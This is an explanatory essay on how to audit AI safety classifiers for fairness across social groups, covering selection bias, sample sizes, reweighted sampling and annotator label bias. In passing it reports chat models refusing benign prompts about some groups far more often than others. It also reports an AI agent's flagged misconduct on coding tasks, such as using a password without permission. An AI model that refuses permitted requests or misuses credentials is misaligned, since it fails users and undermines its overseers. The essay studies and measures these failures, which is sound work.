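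Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show how much selecting prompts by a predicted score can raise the measured failure rate. They ran the chat model Qwen 2.5 7B five times on each of 5,694 safety prompts and saw no unsafe answer to 4,923 of them. A separate model ranked these 4,923 prompts by predicted risk. When the researchers ran each one another 150 times, 16.0% of them produced at least one unsafe answer, compared with 40.8% of the top-ranked tenth. The ranking helped find hidden failures with fewer runs, but an estimate based only on the top tenth would have made such prompts seem 2.5 times as common as they were.

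OpenAI's test of the system that monitors Astra for misuse contains borderline cases from traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI hadn't seen in traffic. Such a test can show whether the monitor recognises known dangers, but because the examples were selected, the share the monitor catches is not an estimate of its true positive rate in traffic.

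### Hard cases and representative traffic at OpenAI

OpenAI's main safety tests, the Production Benchmarks, consist of difficult conversations based on real ones. The company built them around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The tests measure how its chat models respond, but a classifier's error rates on a test set selected this way would be unrepresentative for the same reason.

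For some models, OpenAI has also estimated failure rates on representative traffic. It has the new model rewrite the last answer in past conversations, then labels the results automatically. The table compares the two kinds of test, using figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and from the Astra card.

| Model | Test | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Harassment, Production Benchmarks | 17.8% |
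| GPT-5.5 | Harassment, representative ChatGPT turns | 0.056% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Harassment, representative ChatGPT turns | 0.0086% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unintended outcomes, adversarial workplace tasks | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Serious misbehaviour, internal coding tasks | 0.063% |

GPT-5.5's failure rate for harassment was more than 300 times as high on the benchmark as on representative traffic. The benchmark's difficulty explains only part of this gap. Every benchmark conversation gives the model a chance to fail, whereas the traffic rate counts every turn, and most turns have nothing to do with harassment. Converting one rate into the other would require knowing how many ordinary conversations give the model that chance.

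OpenAI changed its method between the two estimates, so the fall from 0.056% to 0.0086% doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is safer. For the later estimate, it sampled evenly from text-only conversations of users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It also simulated the older GPT-5.5 and compared the results with what that model had done in practice. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. This kind of sample is close to random, but it leaves out everyone who withheld permission. If some groups withhold permission more often, the sample may represent them poorly.

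Astra's traffic estimate comes from 54,218 coding tasks inside OpenAI and concerns the model's own misconduct, such as using a password without permission. Astra received 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are enough to tell the two models apart, but if an auditor split the tasks evenly among four groups of employees, each group would have only about eight or nine of Astra's flags.

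OpenAI mostly breaks its safety results down by type of harm. Exceptions include a test of gender stereotypes in the GPT-5.5 card and separate tests for users under 18 in the Astra card. The scores for teenagers aren't comparable with those for adults, because OpenAI applies stricter rules to teenagers and chose some of its hardest cases for the tests. None of these tests gives a classifier's true and false positive rates by group, and neither do Anthropic's two papers on its Constitutional Classifiers, so outsiders can't use these publications to check whether either company's classifiers satisfy equalised odds.

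### How many harmful messages an audit needs

The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to label a random sample of traffic. If 0.05% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 100,000 contains about 50 harmful messages, or roughly 12 for each of four equally large groups. If the classifier catches 11 of the 12 in one group, its measured true positive rate is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 98.5%. The classifier could be missing almost none of that group's harmful messages or about a third of them.

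Auditors usually want a sample large enough to give them an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and only a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. To compare true rates p₁ and p₂, they need about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases in each group, where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal-distribution values for those two chances. The table applies this formula at a base rate of 0.05%.

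| Rates to tell apart | Cases per group | Random messages per group |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rates of 90% and 70% | 59 harmful | 118,000 |
| True positive rates of 90% and 80% | 197 harmful | 394,000 |
| True positive rates of 90% and 85% | 683 harmful | 1.4 million |
| False positive rates of 0.05% and 0.2% | 8,700 benign | 8,700 |
| False positive rates of 0.05% and 0.1% | 47,000 benign | 47,000 |

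Halving the gap between two true positive rates more than triples the number of cases needed to detect it. Telling 90% from 85% takes 683 harmful messages per group for a single comparison. Four groups form six pairs, and an auditor needs about 1,050 harmful messages per group to keep the risk of a false finding across all six at 5%. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI compared many types of harm at a 10% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few of the changes it reported as significant may be due to chance.

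Measuring false positive rates takes much less reviewing than a reader might infer from the table, because reviewers don't need to read all 47,000 messages. Nearly all of them are benign, so the number of benign messages is known almost exactly. Reviewers need to read only the few dozen that the classifier flagged and count the false alarms. This shortcut doesn't work for the true positive rate, because the missed messages are among the tens of thousands that the classifier didn't flag.

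An auditor can compare groups' false positive rates using ordinary traffic, as long as group labels are available. The reason to use an enriched set is to estimate sensitivity. A balanced set with 683 harmful messages for each of four groups has 2,732 harmful messages in total, which reviewers could label in weeks. It is harder to find those messages without relying on the classifier, user reports or a red team, all of which favour some messages over others.

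### Gaps that appear by chance

Auditors often summarise fairness as the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups. On average, the measured gap is larger than the true gap, because the auditor picks the highest and lowest of several noisy estimates.

With 12 harmful messages per group and a true positive rate of 90% in every group, each group's estimated rate has a standard error of 8.7 percentage points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of four such estimates is about 2.06 standard errors, or 18 points. An exact calculation, which accounts for the classifier catching only whole numbers of messages, gives 17. The table shows the expected gap in percentage points for different numbers of groups.

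| Harmful messages per group | Two groups | Four groups | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| 683 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

An audit that adds more languages will tend to find a larger gap, even if the classifier treats every language alike. Sabadin and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each observed gap with the gap expected by chance.

Another approach is to subtract the variance expected from sampling noise from the observed variance between groups. Suppose a classifier catches 94, 91, 88 and 83 out of 100 harmful messages from each of four groups. The range is 11 points, and the standard deviation across groups is 4.7 points (a variance of 22). Sampling noise alone would produce a variance of about 10. Subtracting this leaves 12, which suggests that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Even this remaining variation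 may be due to chance, since a chi-squared test of whether all four rates are equal gives a p-value of 0.08.

Ratios of false positive rates are just as vulnerable to chance. Suppose the true rate is 0.05% in four groups and the auditor checks 10,000 benign messages from each. The expected count is five flags per group, but on average the highest group will have about seven and the lowest about three, so chance alone can easily produce a ratio above two. An auditor who reports a ratio should give the counts with it.

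In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 openly available chat models, partly on the full ToxiGen collection of about 251,000 machine-generated statements about 13 social groups, roughly half of them toxic. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers to toxic prompts ranged from 0.04% for prompts about Muslims to 0.20% for those about women, a gap of 0.16 percentage points. This gap may be mostly noise, because if the true rate were 0.11% for all 13 groups, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.11 points on average between the highest and lowest rates.

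The same model refused 16.3% of the benign prompts about Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of all benign prompts. With more than 9,000 benign prompts per group, chance alone would make refusal rates range across groups by only about one percentage point, so it does not explain the gap on these prompts. The gap may not be the same for ordinary messages about Jewish people, which may differ from these machine-generated prompts.

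Al Hasan and Biswas's results vary too much between models to support their further conclusion that models protect disabled people least. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, gave harmful answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate, 0.05%, for the same group.

### Sampling by score and correcting for it

An evaluator can favour risky messages and still get an unbiased estimate if every message has a known chance of selection above zero. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used this method daily for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain the design. Each item gets a sampling weight,

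weight = views × (risk score + a small constant),

and its chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models and affects only which items enter the sample. A language model then decides whether each sampled item breaks the rules.

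The estimate corrects for the selection by dividing each item's contribution by its chance of selection, p:

share of views = Σ (views × violation / p) / Σ (views / p),

where "violation" is 1 for items that break the rules and 0 for the rest. An item with a tenth of another's chance of selection counts ten times as much. If the risk model gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but remains unbiased.

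Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations with the same number of labels when it sampled by score as well as by views. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, it can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in the average rate from one week to the next.

Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Using the risk score in the sampling weights narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample from 1.9% to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. This happened because a few sampled items with a tiny chance of selection had such large weights in the estimate that they dominated it.

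A safety auditor could use the same correction to estimate error rates. For one group,

true positive rate = Σ (1/p over caught harmful messages) / Σ (1/p over all harmful messages),

where the sums cover the sampled messages from that group. Dobi and colleagues mainly estimate how common violations are, but they use the same weights to check their language model's labels.

Finding the harmful messages that the classifier misses is still difficult. Suppose a group sends a million messages, of which 500 are harmful. The classifier flags 1,000 messages, including 400 of the harmful ones, so its true positive rate is 80%. An auditor who can label 10,000 messages labels all 1,000 flagged ones and a random sample of 9,000 from the rest. The auditor then knows the false positive rate almost exactly, having read all 600 false alarms.

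The sample of 9,000 unflagged messages contains, on average, about one of the 100 messages the classifier missed. Each miss in the sample represents 111 in the population. The estimated true positive rate is therefore 100% if the auditor finds no misses, which happens about 40% of the time, 78% if the auditor finds one, and 64% if the auditor finds two. The method is correct over many samples, but an estimate from a single sample is very uncertain.

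A score from a different model can help. Suppose a larger, slower model picks out 10,000 of the unflagged messages as suspicious, and these include 80 of the 100 misses. If the auditor spends half of the 9,000 labels on these messages and half on the remaining 989,000, the estimate will be close to 83% about nine times out of ten. In most of the other cases, the labelled sample from the remaining messages will include a miss, and the estimate will be far too low. The second model helps little if it overlooks the same messages as the classifier.

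Pinterest can use one sample for many comparisons because it records how each item's views divide among countries and parts of the site. An AI provider could do the same for language. For dialect or the identities that a text mentions, annotators would need to label only the sampled messages. The sample would still contain few harmful messages from small groups, but the provider could sample those groups at a higher rate and correct for it in the same way.

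### Changing only a name

Another way to compare groups is to keep the message the same and change only a sign of the user's identity, as OpenAI does in its first-person fairness test. The user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale." The language model GPT-4o compares the answers to male and female names and judges whether any differences reflect harmful stereotypes.

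The topic is identical for both names, so it can't explain a difference in the answers. An auditor could run the same test on a safety classifier, checking for flags instead of stereotypes. Matched pairs also need fewer examples to detect a difference. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 benign prompts through the classifier twice, once with each name. It flags 60 prompts whichever name is used, 15 only with the first name and 5 only with the second, for totals of 75 and 65. If these totals came from two unrelated sets of prompts, a difference this large would be common by chance (p = 0.38). Because the prompts are paired, the auditor can set aside the 980 on which the name made no difference and compare 15 with 5, which gives p = 0.04.

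OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts that produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and that it considered about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic. To estimate bias in typical use, it divides the result by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 0.0112 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.0088, a difference within the margin of error. Dividing by ten assumes that the prompts are ten times as difficult for every model, but newer models may have different weaknesses from GPT-4o-mini. It is also much cruder than Pinterest's correction, which uses each item's known chance of selection.

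Matched pairs measure the effect of the name, not the gap in error rates between men and women. Real users also differ in what they ask and how they write, so a classifier could be unaffected by names and still flag one group's benign messages far more often. Haq and Saldías found that two signs of identity can differ in their effect, with Gemma-3-12B reacting much more strongly to a stated identity than to dialect.

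Replacing one group's name with another in a joke or slogan can turn a harmless sentence into an attack, which changes the correct label. Changing the user's name in a request for a fairytale is less likely to change the label, because the request means the same thing whoever makes it.

### Adjusting for a different mix

When an auditor can't change the messages, a statistical adjustment can remove the effect of known differences between them. Al Hasan and Biswas wanted to compare refusal rates for prompts about different social groups, but the share of toxic prompts varied between groups. They calculated an adjusted rate,

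adjusted refusal rate = P(refusal | group, toxic) × P(toxic) + P(refusal | group, benign) × P(benign),

where P(toxic) and P(benign) are the shares in the whole test set. This is the refusal rate that each group would have if all groups had the same mix of toxic and benign prompts.

Suppose a model refuses 50% of toxic prompts and 10% of benign ones, whichever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about group A and 40% of the prompts about group B are toxic, the model refuses 34% of the prompts about A and 26% of those about B. When the rates are adjusted so that half of each group's prompts are toxic, both are 30%, which correctly shows that the model treats the groups alike.

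Al Hasan and Biswas report the observed rate minus the adjusted one, which they call the toxicity-adjusted refusal gap. On ToxiGen, the gap for Llama-3-8B was +1.16 percentage points for physical disability and −0.96 for women. The caption of their table describes positive values as over-protection and negative values as under-protection. But a little algebra shows that the gap equals

(group's toxic share − overall toxic share) × (refusal rate for toxic prompts − refusal rate for benign prompts),

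with both refusal rates taken within the group. If a group has the same toxic share as the whole test set, its gap is zero even if the model refuses twice as many of its benign prompts as of any other group's. The gap therefore measures how much the mix distorted the raw refusal rate and can't show over-protection. Elsewhere in the paper, Al Hasan and Biswas interpret it correctly. To compare how the model treats the groups, readers need the adjusted rates or, better, the separate refusal rates for toxic and benign prompts.

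A set balanced by group and label already measures those separate rates, so adjusting for toxicity adds nothing. An auditor can also adjust for topic. Suppose 40% of biologists' benign messages concern dangerous pathogens, compared with 1% of other users'. The classifier flags 2% of benign messages about pathogens and 0.02% of all other benign messages, regardless of who sends them. The false positive rate is then 0.81% for biologists and 0.04% for everyone else, a ratio of about 20. After adjusting for topic, the two rates are equal.

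Equalised odds concerns the unadjusted rates, so this classifier violates it. The adjusted comparison helps find the cause. It suggests that the difference in error rates comes from how the classifier handles harmless questions about pathogens, rather than from anything else about the people who ask them, so the developers should improve that handling.

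## Label errors that differ between groups

Balancing sorts training examples by group and label, so a wrong label puts an example in the wrong cell. Yu and colleagues assume that every label is correct, which is reasonable for the California hospital data because the labels came from death certificates. Death records are much more reliable than judgements that a text is harmful, although a coroner may sometimes record a suicide as an accident. Human and AI annotators judging harmfulness can also make more mistakes on texts from some groups than from others.

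### Annotators and African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. They estimated from each tweet's words the probability that it was in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection (24,783 tweets) and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the second (about 100,000 tweets).

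A classifier trained on the first collection labelled 46% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The true gap may be larger, because the test used the crowd workers' labels as the correct answers. If a worker wrongly marked a tweet offensive and the classifier did the same, the classifier was scored as correct. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found that all five labelled tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates.

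A correlation between dialect and label doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, since tweets in one dialect could be more offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore had annotators rate 1,351 tweets, collecting five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. When annotators saw only the text, they said 42.5% of the time that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when they also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race.

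The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so the labels depended on what annotators knew about the author. But the experiment doesn't show which ratings were right. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling annotators about an author's race or dialect can reinforce their implicit biases instead of suppressing them.

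To study how annotators' beliefs affect their labels, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people rate 15 posts and another 173 rate parts of a larger set of 571. In the larger set, conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than other annotators did. In the smaller set, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. They were also slightly more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. The same annotators can therefore both miss abuse of Black people and mark Black people's harmless posts as abuse.

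Black and white annotators did not differ clearly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore do little to correct the labels on these posts.

Using AI models as annotators doesn't remove the problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models 20 messages, each in a standard English version and an African American Vernacular English version. Eighteen models called the dialect version toxic more often, and the average difference was 9 percentage points. The dialect versions came from applying a list of grammatical features to standard sentences, so they may not resemble what people write. Törnberg warns that developers are unlikely to notice such a bias by comparing the AI's labels with a small sample of human ones. A sample of a few hundred messages may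 contain only a handful in the dialect, and the human labels may share the bias.

### Labels from members of the targeted group

One remedy for texts that attack a group is to ask members of that group to label them. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts from 828 people in the United States. The posts came from ToxiGen and concerned Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Of the posts, 2,520 were single statements, and the other 4,302 placed a statement in a short conversation written by GPT-4o.

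Three members of the targeted group (the ingroup) and three other people (the outgroup) rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group. Ratings above 3 counted as toxic. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts, usually because the outgroup called a post toxic that the ingroup considered benign. This was especially common for posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, the outgroup more often missed harm that the ingroup saw. Outgroup labels would therefore produce too many false alarms for some groups and too many misses for others.

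Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because two panels of three people from the same group would also disagree on some posts. But ingroup and outgroup ratings differed by more than chance would explain.

Suvarna and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on different sets of labels and tested it on 669 posts, using the ingroup's labels as the correct answers.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
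|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outgroup | 72.3% |
| Majority of both panels | 74.9% |
| Ingroup | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on human labels of any kind. The model trained on ingroup labels classified about 19 more posts correctly than the one trained on outgroup labels, and only two more than the one trained on the majority vote of both panels. The test also favoured the ingroup model, because its training and test labels came from the same kind of annotator. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether error rates became more equal across groups.

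Members of a group often disagree with each other too. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to label posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for a slur against gay men and 0.21 for the b-word. The sample was very small and came from networks of AI researchers, but the low agreement suggests that group membership alone doesn't make someone's label correct.

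Disputed texts like these can account for much of a measured gap. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives for Black people contained reclaimed slurs, a type of test item that exists only for some groups. When the researchers compared only matching sentences, GLM's excess false positive rate for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points.

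### How rarity magnifies labelling errors

Let p be the true prevalence of harmful texts. Let r be the labeller's true positive rate, or recall, and let f be its false positive rate. Then

measured prevalence = r × p + f × (1 − p).

Dobi and colleagues use this formula to check the AI labeller that measures rule-breaking content on Pinterest. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule, even a false positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of the measured violations are false. With a recall of 90%, the measured prevalence is 0.09% + 0.1%, or 0.19%, which is almost twice the true figure. Recall matters much less here, since the measured prevalence would still be 0.15% if recall fell to 50%.

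The same error rate has little effect when violations are common. If 10% of content broke the rule, a labeller with 90% recall would measure a violation rate of 9.09%, and only about 1% of the measured violations would be false.

Labels this accurate would still have had too many errors for the hospital study. Wrongly marking 0.1% of the negative records as suicide deaths would have added about 45,000 false cases to the 40,831 real ones.

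Even trained reviewers can have error rates well above 0.1% on difficult content. On one of Pinterest's test sets, the majority vote of three reviewers had a false positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's, so the single reviewer must have wrongly marked at least 1.9% of the benign items. Reviewers' error rate on ordinary content is probably much lower, because most of it is obviously harmless.

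### A fair classifier that looks unfair

Suppose 0.1% of texts are harmful in each of two groups, and a classifier catches 90% of them in both. The labellers find every harmful text, but they also mark 0.1% of benign texts harmful in group A and 0.4% in group B. The classifier flags 1% of these mislabelled texts. A million texts from each group would give these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
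| Truly harmful texts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly harmful texts, flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Benign texts labelled harmful | 999 | 3,996 |
| Benign texts labelled harmful, flagged | 10 | 40 |
| All texts labelled harmful | 1,999 | 4,996 |
| All texts labelled harmful, flagged | 910 | 940 |
| Measured true positive rate | 46% | 19% |

The true positive rate is 90% in both groups, but an auditor who trusted the labels would conclude that the classifier misses far more harm in group B. If the developer responded by lowering group B's threshold, the classifier would wrongly flag more of group B's harmless texts, which the labellers already mark as harmful too often.

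Labelling errors can also hide real unfairness. Suppose the developer trained the classifier on labels from the same annotators, and it learned to flag 90% of the benign texts they mislabelled. The measured true positive rate is then 90% in both groups. But the classifier wrongly flags about 900 benign texts in group A and 3,600 in group B that the audit counts as correct. This second case may be closer to practice. Dobi and colleagues note that Pinterest's false positives are usually borderline content, which a classifier is also likely to flag.

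Harmful texts that the labellers miss cause a different error. Suppose the labellers find only 750 of 1,000 harmful texts, and the classifier catches 675 of those but only 25 of the other 250. Its measured true positive rate is 90% (675 of 750), but its actual rate is 70% (700 of 1,000). If this happens in only one group, the audit will overstate how well the classifier protects that group.

### What balancing does with wrong labels

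In the example, half of the texts labelled harmful in group A are really benign, and so are four fifths of those in group B. If a developer trained on these labels and drew 500,000 rows from each cell, each mislabelled text from group B would appear about 100 times. The share of mislabelled texts would rise from 0.4% of group B's original texts to 40% of its training rows, and from 0.1% to 25% in group A. Weighting the cells equally would have the same effect.

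If the mistakes are concentrated in texts with certain words, such as reclaimed slurs, the classifier learns to treat those words as harmful. Random mistakes also do damage. Let L be how many times as common a text is among harmful texts as among benign ones. After balancing, an ideal classifier that knows the group would give the text these odds of having a harmful label:

- 0.5 + 0.5 × L in group A
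- 0.8 + 0.2 × L in group B

With a threshold at odds of 50, the classifier flags a text from group A if L is above 99, but one from group B only if L is above 246. It therefore needs much stronger evidence of harm to flag a text from group B, and will miss more of that group's harmful texts.

Without balancing, the odds are about 0.001 + 0.001 × L in group A and 0.004 + 0.001 × L in group B. A threshold at odds of 0.1 then requires an L of about 99 in group A and 96 in group B, so the classifier treats the groups almost alike. In this example, the difference in labelling errors has little effect until the developer balances the data.

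*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a model could learn a false link between African American English and abuse even from perfect annotations. Balancing can weaken that link if it comes from the number of examples for each combination of group and label, but not if it comes from benign texts mislabelled as harmful.

### Correcting for the labeller's errors

If the labeller's error rates are known, the formula for measured prevalence can be solved for the true prevalence:

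p = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the measured prevalence is 0.1999% in group A and 0.4996% in group B. With the right value of f for each group, the correction gives 0.1% for both.

Using a single value of f for both groups would give badly wrong estimates of prevalence. The average f across the two groups is 0.25%, which would give a prevalence of 0.25% in group B and an impossible −0.05% in group A. The labeller's errors therefore have to be estimated separately for each group.

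Estimating a small f takes many benign examples. To estimate group A's rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, an auditor needs about 100,000 benign texts with reliable labels. Group B's rate of 0.4% would take about 400,000 for the same standard error. With only 10,000, the margin of error for group B would be about 0.12 percentage points, which is larger than the prevalence. Recall can be estimated well enough with far fewer examples. If it is about 90%, a hundred harmful examples give a standard error of three percentage points, which changes the corrected prevalence by only about 0.003 points.

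Because of this drawback, Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues recommend the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

Correcting the prevalence also doesn't correct the classifier's true positive rate. Correcting that rate requires the labellers' error rate on flagged texts, which can differ greatly from their overall error rate. If the classifier in the example has a false positive rate of 0.05%, it flags about 500 benign texts in each group. The labellers mark 10 of these as harmful in group A and 40 in group B, so their error rates on these texts are 2% and 8%, both 20 times the overall rates.

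*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction for AI judges that allows error rates to vary. It combines a small set of texts labelled by both humans and the AI judge with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. The human labels give plausible ranges for the judge's recall and false positive rate. The method then finds the failure rate and judge error rates that best fit all the data, keeping the judge's rates within those ranges. A stratified version divides the data into parts and estimates the error rates separately for each.

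Stratifying reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. But the strata were bands of the judge's confidence, not social groups. The same equations could treat each group as a stratum, but each group would need its own human labels. Even if 1,000 benign texts from a group contained no labelling errors, the plausible range for f would run from about 0.01% to 0.2%. Shen and colleagues also show that errors in f matter most when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a small error in the assumed f biases the result about 1,000 times as much as an equal error in recall.

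Having the same AI model label each text several times helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per item. On the main test set, the ten judgements contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudged an item once usually did so again. If a model mistakes a dialect for abuse, a majority vote of its answers will probably be wrong too.

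Expert review can reduce the number of false positives with less work than the sample sizes above suggest. Experts need to reread only the texts that the labellers marked harmful, which number 1,999 in one group and 4,996 in the other, rather than all million texts from each group. If they corrected every mistake in those texts, the measured true positive rate would be 90% in both groups. To find harmful texts that the labellers missed, they would also have to search the texts marked benign.

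Experts can also share the labellers' biases. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites earlier research that found similar biases in experts and crowd workers. If the experts in the example corrected 90% of the labellers' mistakes in each group, the measured true positive rates would be 82% in group A and 65% in group B. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, even though the classifier catches harm equally well in both groups.
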